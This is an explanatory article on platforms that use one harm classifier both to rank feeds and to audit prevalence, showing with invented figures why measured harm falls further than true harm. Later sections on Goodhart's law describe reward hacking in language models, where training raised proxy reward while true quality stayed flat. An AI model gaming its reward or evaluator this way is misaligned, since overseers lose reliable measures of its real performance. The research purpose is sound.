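# Using one classifier both to train a platform's ranking and to audit its harms

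## How platforms score, rank and count harmful content

A harm classifier is a machine-learning model that scores each post, video or comment on a platform by how likely it is to be harmful under a stated policy, such as a ban on hate speech. Social media companies use these scores to rank the feed, moving high-scoring posts down or removing them. The companies or their auditors can also use the scores to report how much harmful content users saw. Scoring, ranking and counting are separate steps, but if ranking and counting both rely on the same classifier, the reported harm can fall much further than the harm users actually see, even if nobody at the company intends to deceive.

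### The classifier and its errors

Most harm classifiers learn from labels, which record people's past decisions about whether particular items broke the policy. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes this process on Facebook and Instagram. A model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech. A separate enforcement system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers, and the model learns from the reviewers' decisions. The model therefore learns how reviewers apply the policy, including their mistakes. Small changes to a post can defeat the model. Meta gives the example of a misleading public-health image, a screenshot of that image, and a near-copy in which two altered words make the headline accurate. People can easily tell that the screenshot matches the original and the near-copy does not, but this is hard for software.

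Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a gradual move to more advanced AI systems. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes tests of tools built on large language models and a plan to rely less on outside moderation firms. Meta still compares each new system's decisions with those of its most experienced human reviewers before letting the system enforce anything.

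A score settles nothing until somebody chooses a threshold, the score at or above which the platform treats an item as harmful. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, of which careful judges would call 100 harmful, and a classifier sorts them as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (hits) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 (false alarms) | 9,702 (correct passes) | 9,900 |
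| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged, here 9,702 out of 9,900, or 98%. Lowering the threshold for flagging increases sensitivity but reduces specificity, because the classifier catches more of the 20 harmful items it missed but also flags more harmless ones. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

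Of the 278 flagged posts, 198 are harmless, even though both percentages look good. Harmful posts are so rare that 2% of the harmless posts is more than 80% of the harmful ones. Rarity also makes the share of all decisions that are correct a poor measure of quality. The classifier in the table gets 97.8% of its decisions right, but a classifier that flags nothing would get 99%. For this reason Wei, Zufall and Jia, in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, prefer recall (another name for sensitivity) and precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful (29% in the table).

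Some users of a classifier read its score as a probability instead of applying a threshold. That reading is accurate only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 30% of the items scoring 0.3 are harmful. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, warn against assuming that a classifier built elsewhere is calibrated, and cite earlier findings that deep neural networks tend to give overconfident scores. One way to correct the scores is to have people label a sample of items, group the sample into bands by score, and replace each raw score with the share of harmful items in its band.

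The correction is reliable only for content like that in the sample. Two kinds of post can get the same score even though one is harmful more often than the other. If the mix of the two shifts, the correction becomes inaccurate even if the classifier hasn't changed. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a classifier is useful. A classifier that scored all 10,000 posts 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated for that collection, but it could not tell any post from any other.

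### From score to feed

Meta's *Ranking and content* describes how Facebook ranks posts from a user's friends, Pages and Groups. The system collects candidate posts and thousands of signals about them. From these signals, more than 100 models make predictions, such as how likely the user is to comment on a post or share it, and whether the post is problematic and should get less distribution. The system then combines the predictions into one relevance score per post, which largely determines the order.

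A harm score can enter this process at three points. The bluntest is removal, where the platform deletes anything that scores at or above a threshold before ranking begins. Facebook, for example, leaves content it has flagged for violating its rules out of the candidates for ranking. Removal discards most of the information in the score. With a threshold of 0.90, the platform removes a post that scores 0.91 but ranks one that scores 0.89 as if it had scored zero.

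Demotion uses more of that information. It lowers an item's place in the feed because of its score, without removing the item. Meta's *Taking action* lists removal and reduced distribution as separate measures, the second often for problematic content that does not quite meet the standard for the first. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, the size of the reduction may depend on how confident the prediction is and on how often the poster has broken the rules before. In its simplest form demotion is a subtraction:

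rank value = predicted engagement − λ × harm score

Here λ (lambda) is a weight that the platform sets. Take a post with predicted engagement 0.60 and harm score 0.10, and a second post with 0.75 and 0.50. At λ = 0 the second post ranks higher. At λ = 0.5 the values become 0.55 and 0.50, so the first post ranks higher, as it does at any λ above 0.375. The calculation uses the second post's harm score, whether or not the post is actually harmful.

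Some papers use more elaborate versions of the same subtraction. *First, do no harm* (2026), on media recommendations for people at risk of suicide, multiplies the penalty by an estimate of the user's current vulnerability, so the penalty is zero for a user who shows no sign of risk. *CoSimRec* (2026), which simulates coordinated posting in a recommender system, subtracts four separately weighted penalties, including one for low credibility and one for signs of synchronised activity.

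The platforms' own formulas often include predictions of how users will react. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* explains that the feed code X published adds up predicted actions, with negative weights for the chance that a user will block or mute the author or report the post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* examined an earlier version of the site's formula, which also gave predicted negative feedback a high weight. Meta lowers posts that it expects a user to hide or report. These predictions only partly match harm, because users report posts they merely dislike and some people enjoy content that plainly breaks the rules.

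The third way to use a harm score is to train the ranking model on it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise an objective, which the platform can define as the average engagement of the items shown minus λ times their average harm score. The formula resembles the one for demotion, but here the penalty affects what the model learns. Engineers can restore the old feed after demotion by setting λ to zero, but they can't do this after training because the penalty has already shaped the model's parameters. The model will avoid showing new posts with features that went with high harm scores in its training data, even if the classifier never scores those posts. Those features may be signs of real harm, or just words and formats that trigger the classifier.

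### Why platforms count views

To find out whether any of this protects people, a platform needs to count the harmful content that got through. The number of posts it took down is a poor measure of that. Wei and colleagues point out that takedowns of hate speech could rise because there is more hate speech, because the platform is moderating more, or because its policy changed, and nobody can tell which from the count alone.

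The usual alternative is prevalence, the share of all content views that went to harmful content:

prevalence = views of harmful content ÷ views of all content

Meta records a view when a piece of content appears on a user's screen. A prevalence of 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views were of content that broke the relevant policy.

Platforms count views because a post harms no one in the audience unless someone sees it, and a single post can reach millions. If the 10,000 posts in the table collect a million views in total and each of the 100 harmful posts gets 10 views, the harmful posts account for 1,000 views and prevalence is 0.1%. If one of them spreads and gets 50,000 views while the other 99 stay at 10, prevalence is 5.1%. In both cases, 1% of the posts are harmful. Demotion can likewise change prevalence but not the percentage of posts that are harmful, because it doesn't remove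 any posts.

Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* compares prevalence to air-quality testing, which measures the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The figure includes harmful views whatever their cause. Some happen before anyone detects or reports the post, or while it waits for review. Others happen because the company reviewed the post and wrongly left it up, or because nobody ever detected or reported it.

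Even a perfect measurement of prevalence has limits. It assumes, as Meta openly states, that the impact of violating content is proportional to how often people view it. A thousand harmful views count the same whether a thousand people had one each or ten people had a hundred each. A companion figure, user reach, measures the share of users who saw at least one harmful item. Since prevalence is a ratio, it also roughly halves if harmless views double while harmful views stay the same. Prevalence is a share of views, but it is easily confused with a share of posts, which is how Wei and colleagues describe Facebook's figure.

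### Two ways to get the number

The platform knows the fraction's denominator, the total number of views, from its logs. The numerator is harder to count because a person or a system has to decide which views were harmful. True harm is the figure that careful judges would report if they applied the policy to every view. No large platform can have every view judged this way, so every published number is measured harm, the figure that some instrument produces instead.

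The easier way to measure prevalence is to use the classifier. The platform already has a score for nearly everything it shows, so an analyst can count the views of items at or above the threshold and divide by all views. The result covers the whole platform and takes almost no work to update each day, but the classifier's errors carry over into it. In the table, the classifier flags 278 posts where 100 are harmful, so if all posts had equal views, the flag count would put prevalence at 2.8% instead of the true 1%. Adding up the scores as though they were probabilities avoids the threshold, but the estimate will be wrong if the scores are badly calibrated. Wu and Resnick call both procedures naive. They also object that a classifier may be applied to content unlike anything in its training data, including terms that did not exist when it was trained.

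The second approach is to draw a random sample of views, judge the content of each one afresh against the policy, and calculate the share that is harmful. Meta uses human reviewers for its published prevalence figures. Two reviewers may label the same item, with a third to break a tie, and Meta reports the result as a range to reflect sampling error. A language model working from the written policy can also do the judging, as at Pinterest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains that scores from Pinterest's enforcement models help choose which items to sample but never serve as labels.

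Sampling is slower and more expensive than counting flags, especially for rare harms. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 views contains about ten harmful ones, too few for a precise estimate. The judges also make mistakes, but their verdicts can differ from the classifier's, which is the most important property once the classifier has decided what people see.

### Who does the auditing

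An audit here means any attempt to establish how much harmful content a platform shows its users. An auditor's findings depend heavily on the data it can see. The platform's own teams see the most, including the content, the scores, the ranking weights and the log of views, so they can use either method. They also decide what to publish. Pinterest, for instance, keeps its absolute prevalence levels for sensitive policies confidential, and Dobi and colleagues report mostly relative results. An auditing firm hired by the platform has only the records that its contract or the law lets it see. If those records contain scores but no fresh labels, the firm can check little beyond the platform's arithmetic.

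Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, services with more than 45 million monthly users there must assess the risks they create and, every six months, report on their content moderation. The reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. Wei and colleagues object that the Act doesn't specify which metric or labels to use for this, so a company could choose the ones that make it look best.

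Outside researchers typically work from public posts and a classifier of their own choosing, without a record of what each user saw. For years that classifier was often Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 50 papers that used it for large-scale studies of online discourse. Wu and Resnick used it, after calibrating it on labels from crowdworkers, to estimate that in 2022 about 13% of comments on news topics were toxic on YouTube, 9% on Twitter/X and 8% on Reddit. These percentages count a toxic comment that nobody read the same as one at the top of a thread. Jigsaw will end the service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers will need another classifier.

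A platform has reasons to want its harm figure lower, whoever produces it, and it controls the feed that the figure describes. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) therefore concludes that, before relying on a safety metric, auditors should work out how it behaves when the platform is actively optimising against it.

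## What counts as using one classifier for both jobs

A platform uses one harm classifier for both jobs when the scores affect which content people see and the platform or its auditor also calculates the harm figure from those scores. The test is what would happen if someone changed the classifier to give one kind of post a lower score while the posts themselves stayed the same. The platform is using it for both jobs only if those posts would get more views and the harm figure would be lower for them even if their views had not changed.

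A formula makes the overlap visible. Let vᵢ be the number of views of item i and sᵢ its score. A harm figure built from scores has the form

measured harm = Σ vᵢ g(sᵢ) ÷ Σ vᵢ

where g is whatever rule turns a score into an amount of harm. With a threshold, g is 1 for scores at or above it and 0 for the rest. With calibrated scores, g is the share of items in that score band that are harmful. True harm has the same form, except that the careful judges' verdict on each item, 1 or 0, replaces g(sᵢ).

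Ranking makes a post's views, vᵢ, depend on its score, sᵢ, whether through removal, demotion or training. When the same classifier is used for both jobs, the score therefore enters the sum twice, through vᵢ and through g(sᵢ), and the platform takes views away from the same posts that the formula counts as harmful. Harmful posts with low scores keep their views and add little or nothing to the figure. How much this matters depends on the classifier's errors. If the classifier were perfect, g(sᵢ) would equal the judges' verdict and the two figures would agree.

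### Freeman's principle and Kissner's rule

The idea comes from people who fight spam and fake accounts. *You Can't Just Turn the Crank*, a talk on machine learning against online abuse by Facebook research scientist David Freeman (2018), asked among other things how a company can get good labels for its models. Labels stop being useful for measurement if the company also uses the signals behind them to block accounts. Suppose a company labels an account fake if it comes from a suspicious network address, and then blocks every such address. Fake accounts from other addresses remain, but the company's labels will now show none.

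Freeman (2020), in *The Abuse Uncertainty Principle*, held that "you can use a metric for measurement or detection, but not both." He argued that blocking abusers is easier than counting all of them, including the ones that detection systems miss. If a signal reveals the missed abusers, a company will be tempted to block on it, and will then need a new signal to measure the abuse that remains. He described measurement as a project that is never finished. Freeman's slides present the principle as a corollary of Goodhart's law and mention that Facebook split its spam signals into two classes, presumably one for measurement and one for detection. They also put the word "proof" in quotation marks, and the principle is better read as a rule of thumb than as a theorem, since a perfect signal could do both jobs.

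Lea Kissner, a former chief information security officer of Twitter, gave a similar warning about metrics in general. Kissner's talk *Bad Metrics and Very Bad Decisions* (2023) was about measures that lead product teams to harm users' privacy without knowing it. The slides, *Metric Perversity & Very Bad Decisions*, describe a gauge as an indirect sign that a system is working well and give the rule "Don't use a gauge as a lever." For example, connections between people on a social network are a sign that the product is succeeding, but a team that sets out to increase them will also create unwelcome ones, including some that lead to harassment. The number of connections then stops indicating success, and the product may be worse. Kissner recommends that teams that have to use a gauge as a lever anyway add a guard metric, such as a separate check for bad traffic in a sample.

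### Five arrangements

The simplest case of double use is filtering content with a model and then using the same model to measure what remains. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment at Pinterest. For one group of users, Pinterest removed items that scored 0.70 or more for a certain content category. For another group, it removed items that scored 0.10 or more for a different category. It then used the same scores, calibrated on language-model labels, to estimate how many views still went to each category. The two categories' estimated shares of views fell by 27.0% and 36.0%. When a language model labelled separate samples from each group, the estimated falls were only 19.4% and 23.5%.

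Xu and colleagues say the two methods agree because all the score-based estimates fall within the 95% confidence intervals of the labelled ones. In their own figures, three of the four do. The fourth, 0.87%, is just below its interval of 0.91% to 1.11%. Chance could explain some of the difference, and the categories may not be harmful ones (the paper's examples include recipes and AI-generated content). Still, both gaps are in the direction that double use would produce.

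Suppose the platform filters with a model but has people label a random sample of the remaining views. This isn't double use, because each verdict comes from a person looking at the content. It can become double use if the reviewers see the model's scores. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a positive result on one test may lead doctors to search harder for disease on the next, and a reviewer who knows that a post scored 0.95 may likewise search harder for harm.

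A platform can also use the score only to choose which views to label, as Pinterest does in its daily harm measurement. This isn't double use, because each item's weight in the estimate offsets its chance of selection. An item that is ten times as likely to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much when it does, so the score's effect cancels out on average. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation by making the scores progressively worse at separating violating items from the rest. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value, though the confidence intervals widened by up to 63%. The method needs every item to have some chance of selection. If low-scoring items had none, harmful posts that the classifier missed could never enter the sample, and the estimate would again depend on the classifier's output.

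Auditing with a retrained version of the ranking model is harder to classify. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained toxicity classifiers repeatedly, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting point for training. For about 30% of the texts, the decision could change with the seed, which could be a reason to accept a retrained model as a check on its predecessor. But a new seed doesn't remove mistakes that come from the labels, such as a slur that reviewers consistently failed to recognise. If reviewers mostly see posts that the old version flagged, the new version will also learn little about what the old one missed. It is better to treat versions trained on the same labels as one classifier, because if the definition depended on the exact parameters, a platform could avoid meeting it by retraining every week.

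If a platform trains its ranking with one classifier and counts harms with another vendor's model trained on the same labels, it is not strictly using one classifier for both jobs, but the second model is not an independent measure either. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied how often separate models fail on the same cases. They divided the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected from chance alone. For example, if two models each fail on 20% of cases and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on 4%. If both actually fail on 12%, the ratio is 3. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made joint failures more common. Building on the same base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

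Models from rival companies can make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rise and fall together exactly. Forecasting differs from content moderation, and some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Still, the result shows that an auditor can't assume that models from different companies err independently, and has to measure how much their errors overlap.

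### Similar problems with different remedies

Creators evade a classifier when they change their posts to get lower scores, for example by misspelling a slur. Double use can occur without any change to the posts, and creators needn't know that a classifier exists. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* also distinguishes a platform's gaming of an audit metric from evasion by users, and notes that the British regulator Ofcom uses "gaming" for the users' behaviour. The two problems can occur together, since demotion rewards creators whose harmful posts score low, but a platform could stop all evasion and still have a misleading harm figure.

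Leakage of test data into training is another kind of contamination. A model trained on the test items will seem more accurate than it is. Fresh test items fix this problem, but they don't fix double use. If one classifier both ranks today's posts and judges them for the audit, its mistakes affect the audit's result even if it wasn't trained on any of those posts.

The closest parallel to using one classifier for both jobs is incorporation bias in medicine. Researchers evaluate a diagnostic test by comparing it with a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who has the disease. Incorporation bias arises when the test is itself part of that standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study testing whether a hand X-ray can predict which finger fractures will need surgery,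 when the surgeons look at the X-ray to decide whether to operate. The three police studies it reviews had the same flaw, because they used one sobriety test both as the test under evaluation and as the reference for impairment. Incorporation usually makes a test look more accurate, although the Catalog of Bias, an online reference work, notes that it can also make a test look less accurate.

The same AI system can score very differently against different references. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 34 of them, the reference was a reading of the same image the AI had analysed, or the reviewers couldn't establish what it was. One commercial platform had a sensitivity of 92.3% against experts reading the same images and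 47.9% against a separate three-dimensional scan.

Double use resembles this because the classifier supplies the standard it should be checked against. But a ranking classifier also changes which posts make up the views the platform measures, whereas a dental AI doesn't alter patients' teeth before somebody checks its accuracy.

A team can use one classifier for both jobs without bad intent. It might try five settings for the demotion weight and keep the one with the lowest reported harm. Every engineer may want a safer feed, but this procedure still selects the setting that most lowers the classifier's scores. Kissner illustrates this with security incidents, which companies often count from reports by staff and outsiders. The easiest way to lower the count is to discourage reporting, and people can undermine a measurement without meaning to.

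### The case for double use

The main attraction of using one classifier for both jobs is cost. Xu and colleagues estimate that labelling about 60,000 samples per experimental group per day would take on the order of a billion labels per category per year. Pinterest instead reuses labels it already collects to calibrate its scores, which lets it cover about 250 groups a day at no extra labelling cost. Cost is now much less of a concern for a platform-wide figure. According to Dobi and colleagues, labels from a language model cost about 95% less than human review, and their system labels more than a million items a day. A platform with such a system can afford to measure harm without using the ranking classifier's verdicts.

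Fresh labels are still too expensive for hundreds of simultaneous experiments, and Kissner's guard metric is a reasonable compromise for them. Pinterest has checked its score-based estimates against labelled samples about 300 times, and the score-based 95% interval contained the labelled estimate in 92% of those checks. But they include routine daily checks of the whole platform, and they compared levels, not changes. In the filtering experiment, the levels were close but the estimated reductions differed by 7.6 and 12.5 percentage points, so experiments that filter on the score need their own labelled samples.

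Scoring every item also lets an analyst detect changes too small for a labelled sample to confirm. In one Pinterest experiment, labelled samples showed a category's share of views falling from 3.83% to 3.67%, a difference that could easily be chance. The scores, compared day by day, showed a fall of 4.2% that was very unlikely to be chance. But counting more views reduces only random error. The daily comparisons all use the same calibration, so if filtering has made that calibration wrong, the error will recur in the same direction every day and look as convincing as a real fall. Scores are safer when the change being tested is unrelated to them. When Pinterest redesigned a menu icon, for example, both methods correctly showed no significant change.

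The standard a company enforces is its written policy, and a classifier is only one attempt to apply it. This weakens an argument from consistency that defenders of double use can also make, that a company should measure harm by the standard it enforces so that its teams aren't held responsible for a figure their tools weren't built to improve. Pinterest measures harm against its written policy and counts a wrongly flagged borderline item as a measurement error. A figure tied to the classifier would also be less consistent over time, because each new version of the classifier would change what counts as harmful.

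Defining harm as whatever the classifier flags would make the reported figure correct by definition, but a post could then become harmless because an engineer chose a different random seed. The definition has some merit, since policies are vague at the edges and somebody or something has to decide the borderline cases. But Gomez and colleagues found that models often disagreed even about texts on which human annotators were unanimous, so the problem isn't limited to borderline cases. Platforms also let reviewers overturn the classifier's decisions, and they retrain it on the corrections, which would make no sense if the classifier couldn't be wrong.

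Users may not mean the same thing by harm as the platform does. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) points out that a harassment classifier can miss what users experience as harassment, partly because platforms and users define it differently and partly because it depends on context, such as the relationship between the user and the harasser. Careful judges applying a written policy could miss some of this too. Surveys can detect unwanted experiences that other measures miss. They also provide evidence that ranking on a classifier can benefit users, since changing the ranking weight on a nudity classifier can change how many users say they have seen nudity.

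## Why measured harm falls further than true harm

Suppose a platform records 1,000,000 views in a day, and 20,000 of them (2%) are of harmful posts. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, so it flags 16,000 of the harmful views and misses 4,000. It also flags 1% of the 980,000 harmless views, which adds 9,800 false alarms. A report that counted flags would put prevalence at 25,800 in a million, or 2.58%. (The numbers are invented.)

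The platform then removes everything the classifier flagged. Of the 974,200 views that remain, 4,000 are harmful, so true prevalence is 0.41%. Prevalence measured with the same classifier is 0%, because the platform has removed every post the classifier would count as harmful.

The removal cut true prevalence by 79%, but measured prevalence fell by 100%. In percentage points, measured harm fell by 2.58 and true harm by 1.59. Nearly all of that difference comes from the 9,800 false alarms, which were counted first as harm and then as harm prevented. Without them, measured harm would have fallen from 1.6% to 0%, which is almost exactly the true fall in percentage points. The final figure of 0% would still have been wrong, because it left out the 4,000 harmful views that the classifier missed.

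### The general formula

If p is the original prevalence, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then after removal

remaining prevalence = p(1 − Se) ÷ [p(1 − Se) + (1 − p)Sp]

The numerator is the share of all views that are harmful and that the classifier misses. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and that the classifier does not flag. In the example, the ratio is 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.9702), or 0.41%.

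The true prevalence that remains here depends much more on sensitivity than on specificity. Raising sensitivity to 0.90 halves it to 0.21%, while raising specificity to 0.999 hardly changes it. The reported prevalence is 0% regardless of either, even if the classifier catches only one harmful view in ten and leaves true prevalence at 1.82%.

A standard correction for the classifier's error rates doesn't fix the count, because it assumes that sensitivity is still 0.80 and specificity still 0.99. The classifier flags none of the remaining posts, so among them sensitivity is 0 and specificity is 1. The correction therefore turns the reported 0% into an impossible −1.3%. Calibrated scores would give the right answer. Harmful views made up 0.41% of unflagged views both before and after the removal, so an analyst could assign each unflagged view that probability. Wu and Resnick distinguish the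 assumptions behind the two methods. The correction requires the distribution of scores to stay the same among harmful posts and among harmless ones, while calibration requires only that the share of harmful posts at each score stay the same. Removing posts by score alone violates only the first assumption.

### When the missed posts get more views

This section has so far assumed that the missed posts keep the views they had. But a feed also ranks on predicted engagement, and a harmful post with a low harm score receives almost no penalty. If harmful posts attract more clicks than the harmless posts they compete with, the ranking will move the missed posts up.

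| | Harmful views | Harmless views | True prevalence | Classifier's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 20,000 | 980,000 | 2.00% | 2.58% |
| After removal | 4,000 | 970,200 | 0.41% | 0% |
| Missed posts get 3 times the views | 12,000 | 970,200 | 1.22% | 0% |
| Missed posts get 5 times the views | 20,000 | 970,200 | 2.02% | 0% |

At three times the views, more than half the improvement is lost. At about five times, the feed is as harmful as before the platform removed anything. The break-even multiple is Sp ÷ (1 − Se), which is 4.95 here and doesn't depend on how common harm was initially. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.50 would break even at about twice the views.

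Calibrated scores also underestimate harm in this case. The analyst's 0.41% estimate came from a feed in which missed harmful posts got views at the same rate as harmless posts with the same score. When engagement favours the harmful posts, the estimate stays at 0.41% but the true figure is 1.22%.

The size of the multiple on a real platform is an empirical question, and it could be below one if the missed posts are mostly dull. Some formal work leaves these posts out. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) studies a recommender that maximises clicks minus λ times the probability of harm, but it assumes perfect filtering, so users find harmful items only outside the platform. If users' tastes are also fixed, the best policy in this model is to maximise clicks, whatever the value of λ, because a user who clicks on a recommendation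 isn't looking for something worse elsewhere. In the million-view example, the extra clicks go to harmful posts that the filter missed, so maximising clicks increases harm.

### Demotion and the optimizer's curse

Demotion removes nothing, and it uses the whole range of scores, so it needs a different model. Let harm now be a matter of degree, and let

score = harm + error

where harm and error are independent, both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and both are differences from the average post. Suppose 60% of the variance in scores comes from harm and 40% from error. That makes the correlation between score and harm 0.77, which would be respectable for many classifiers.

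A post may score 1.0 below average partly because it is less harmful and partly because the classifier underrated its harm. If true harm and classifier error are normally distributed, they contribute to this gap on average in proportion to their variances, so the post's expected harm is 0.6 below average and the remaining 0.4 is error. Likewise, if the platform moves views towards low-scoring posts until the feed's average score has fallen by 1.0, true harm falls by 0.6. This assumes that the ranking depends only on the score, not on anything else related to harm, such as engagement.

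*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the same model to the scores that guide the training of language models, and there too the true gain is a fixed fraction of the measured gain. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that this still holds when the goal and the error are correlated. The fraction is then (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, a covariance of 0.2 gives a fraction of 0.57, and a covariance of −0.2 gives 0.67. They require a to be larger than b, which guarantees that the fraction is positive. If error varies more than harm does, and the classifier underrates the worst posts badly enough, the fraction can be negative, and then demotion makes the feed more harmful.

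Decision analysts call this problem the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes someone who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest is too high on average, because an overestimated alternative is more likely to be picked. In their simplest example, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all truly worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, although the true value is zero. With five alternatives it would average 1.16. Similarly, when a team tries five demotion weights and keeps the one with the lowest reported harm, that figure tends to be too low.

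The curse weakens as the true values of the alternatives move further apart, a result that still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the original paper's simulated figures. For the team with five settings, the source of the errors also matters. If the errors come from the small number of views in each test, running the winner again on fresh traffic will expose them. But if a setting won because it favours posts whose harm the classifier underestimates, it will win again on fresh traffic by about the same margin.

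Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this kind of failure regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. They also model the proxy as the goal plus normal noise, and they hold that no inexact metric can avoid the effect. That is slightly too strong, because some inexact metrics still rank everything correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is off by a constant. A classifier that scored every post 0.1 too high would misstate the level of harm, but ranking by its scores would do no damage.

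Regressional Goodhart is also the easiest kind to correct. Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian methods that pull each estimate back towards what the analyst expected beforehand, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) offers the same remedy for regressional Goodhart. In the model above, this means multiplying every reported fall by 0.6. But the platform can't get the 0.6 from the scores, which look the same whether 60% or 20% of their variance is due to harm, so somebody has to judge the posts.

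### What a trained ranking model adds

A demotion rule has one number to tune, while a ranking model trained on engagement minus λ times the harm score has many parameters and can use features the rule ignores, such as a post's format, language, length, topic and author. Whether using these features helps depends on what they predict.

Suppose first that the classifier's errors are random and unrelated to any feature. A ranking model trained on its scores can then learn only which kinds of post are truly less harmful, because the errors are unpredictable. When the model shows more of those posts, measured and true harm fall by the same amount. Demoting posts one by one according to their scores makes measured harm fall further than true harm, because it favors posts that the classifier happened to score as less harmful than they are.

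Classifiers' errors usually have a pattern, though. A slur that reviewers failed to recognise, or a format that the classifier reads badly, produces mistakes in the same direction every time, and features can predict those. If the predictable parts of harm and error are independent and normal, the 0.6 becomes

true fall ÷ measured fall = H ÷ (H + E)

where H is the variance in harm that the features predict and E is the variance in error that they predict. If they predict 0.2 of the 0.6 due to harm, and 0.3 of the 0.4 due to error, the fraction drops to 0.4. The worst case is a model with excellent information about where the classifier errs and little about harm.

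The model can find the errors without labels for them. The three posts below, with invented values, illustrate this for a classifier that reads text well but misses words shown inside a video.

| | Predicted engagement | Harm score | Value at λ = 0.5 | Value at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text post | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.05 |
| Harmful video | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Harmless post | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

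The harmful video comes first at both weights. Raising λ pushes the text post further down but leaves the video 0.15 ahead of the harmless post, because those two have the same harm score. Demotion would put these three posts in the same order, but a trained model will also rank new videos in this format higher before the classifier has scored them.

Over time this can change what the feed contains, and so how accurate the classifier is. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term extremal Goodhart for cases where selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Their example is an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. A classifier trained on last year's ordinary posts has a similar problem once the feed is full of the kinds of posts it scores lowest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*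 (2026), a survey, describes the same shift in language models, where strong optimisation leads to kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A platform that estimated the 0.6 on its old feed can't assume it holds for the new one, because that would be extrapolation.

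Causal Goodhart occurs when an optimiser changes something that correlated with the goal but didn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. If long answers tend to be good only because informative answers are long, selecting for length produces longer answers but not better ones. On a platform, posts that link to a source might be less harmful because careful people add links. A ranking that favours links will soon get more of them without making people more careful. Replacing a caption with one that scores lower on the harm classifier, while the content stays the same, is a purer case. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this metric manipulation, which they compare to a teacher changing the grades.

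Adversarial Goodhart, the last of the four kinds, requires someone with different aims from the platform's, such as a creator who learns which spellings get past the classifier. A trained ranking can produce the other three without such a person.

Experiments on language models show how far measured and true results can diverge. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model was trained on legal reasoning, and its proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 evaluations while its true reward stayed near zero. The proxy rewarded surface features such as citations and legalese, so the result applies to a poor proxy rather than a typical one. A harm classifier with a correlation of 0.77 would do better at first.

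### When more optimisation helps, stalls or harms

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine whether a flawed proxy can ever be safe to optimise without limit. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of policies (here, ways of ranking), the proxy favours one and the true objective favours the other. They prove that if the available policies can vary continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all policies as the true objective does, or gives them all the same score and so is useless. This holds even if the choice is limited to policies that are already nearly the best. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

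The proof relies on total reward being a weighted sum of how often each thing happens. A harm figure has the same form, since it multiplies each post's views by a value for that post and adds up the results. In the million-view example, moving 100 views from a harmless post that the classifier flags to a harmful post that it misses lowers measured harm by 100 views and raises true harm by 100. This is possible if the classifier makes even one false alarm and one miss.

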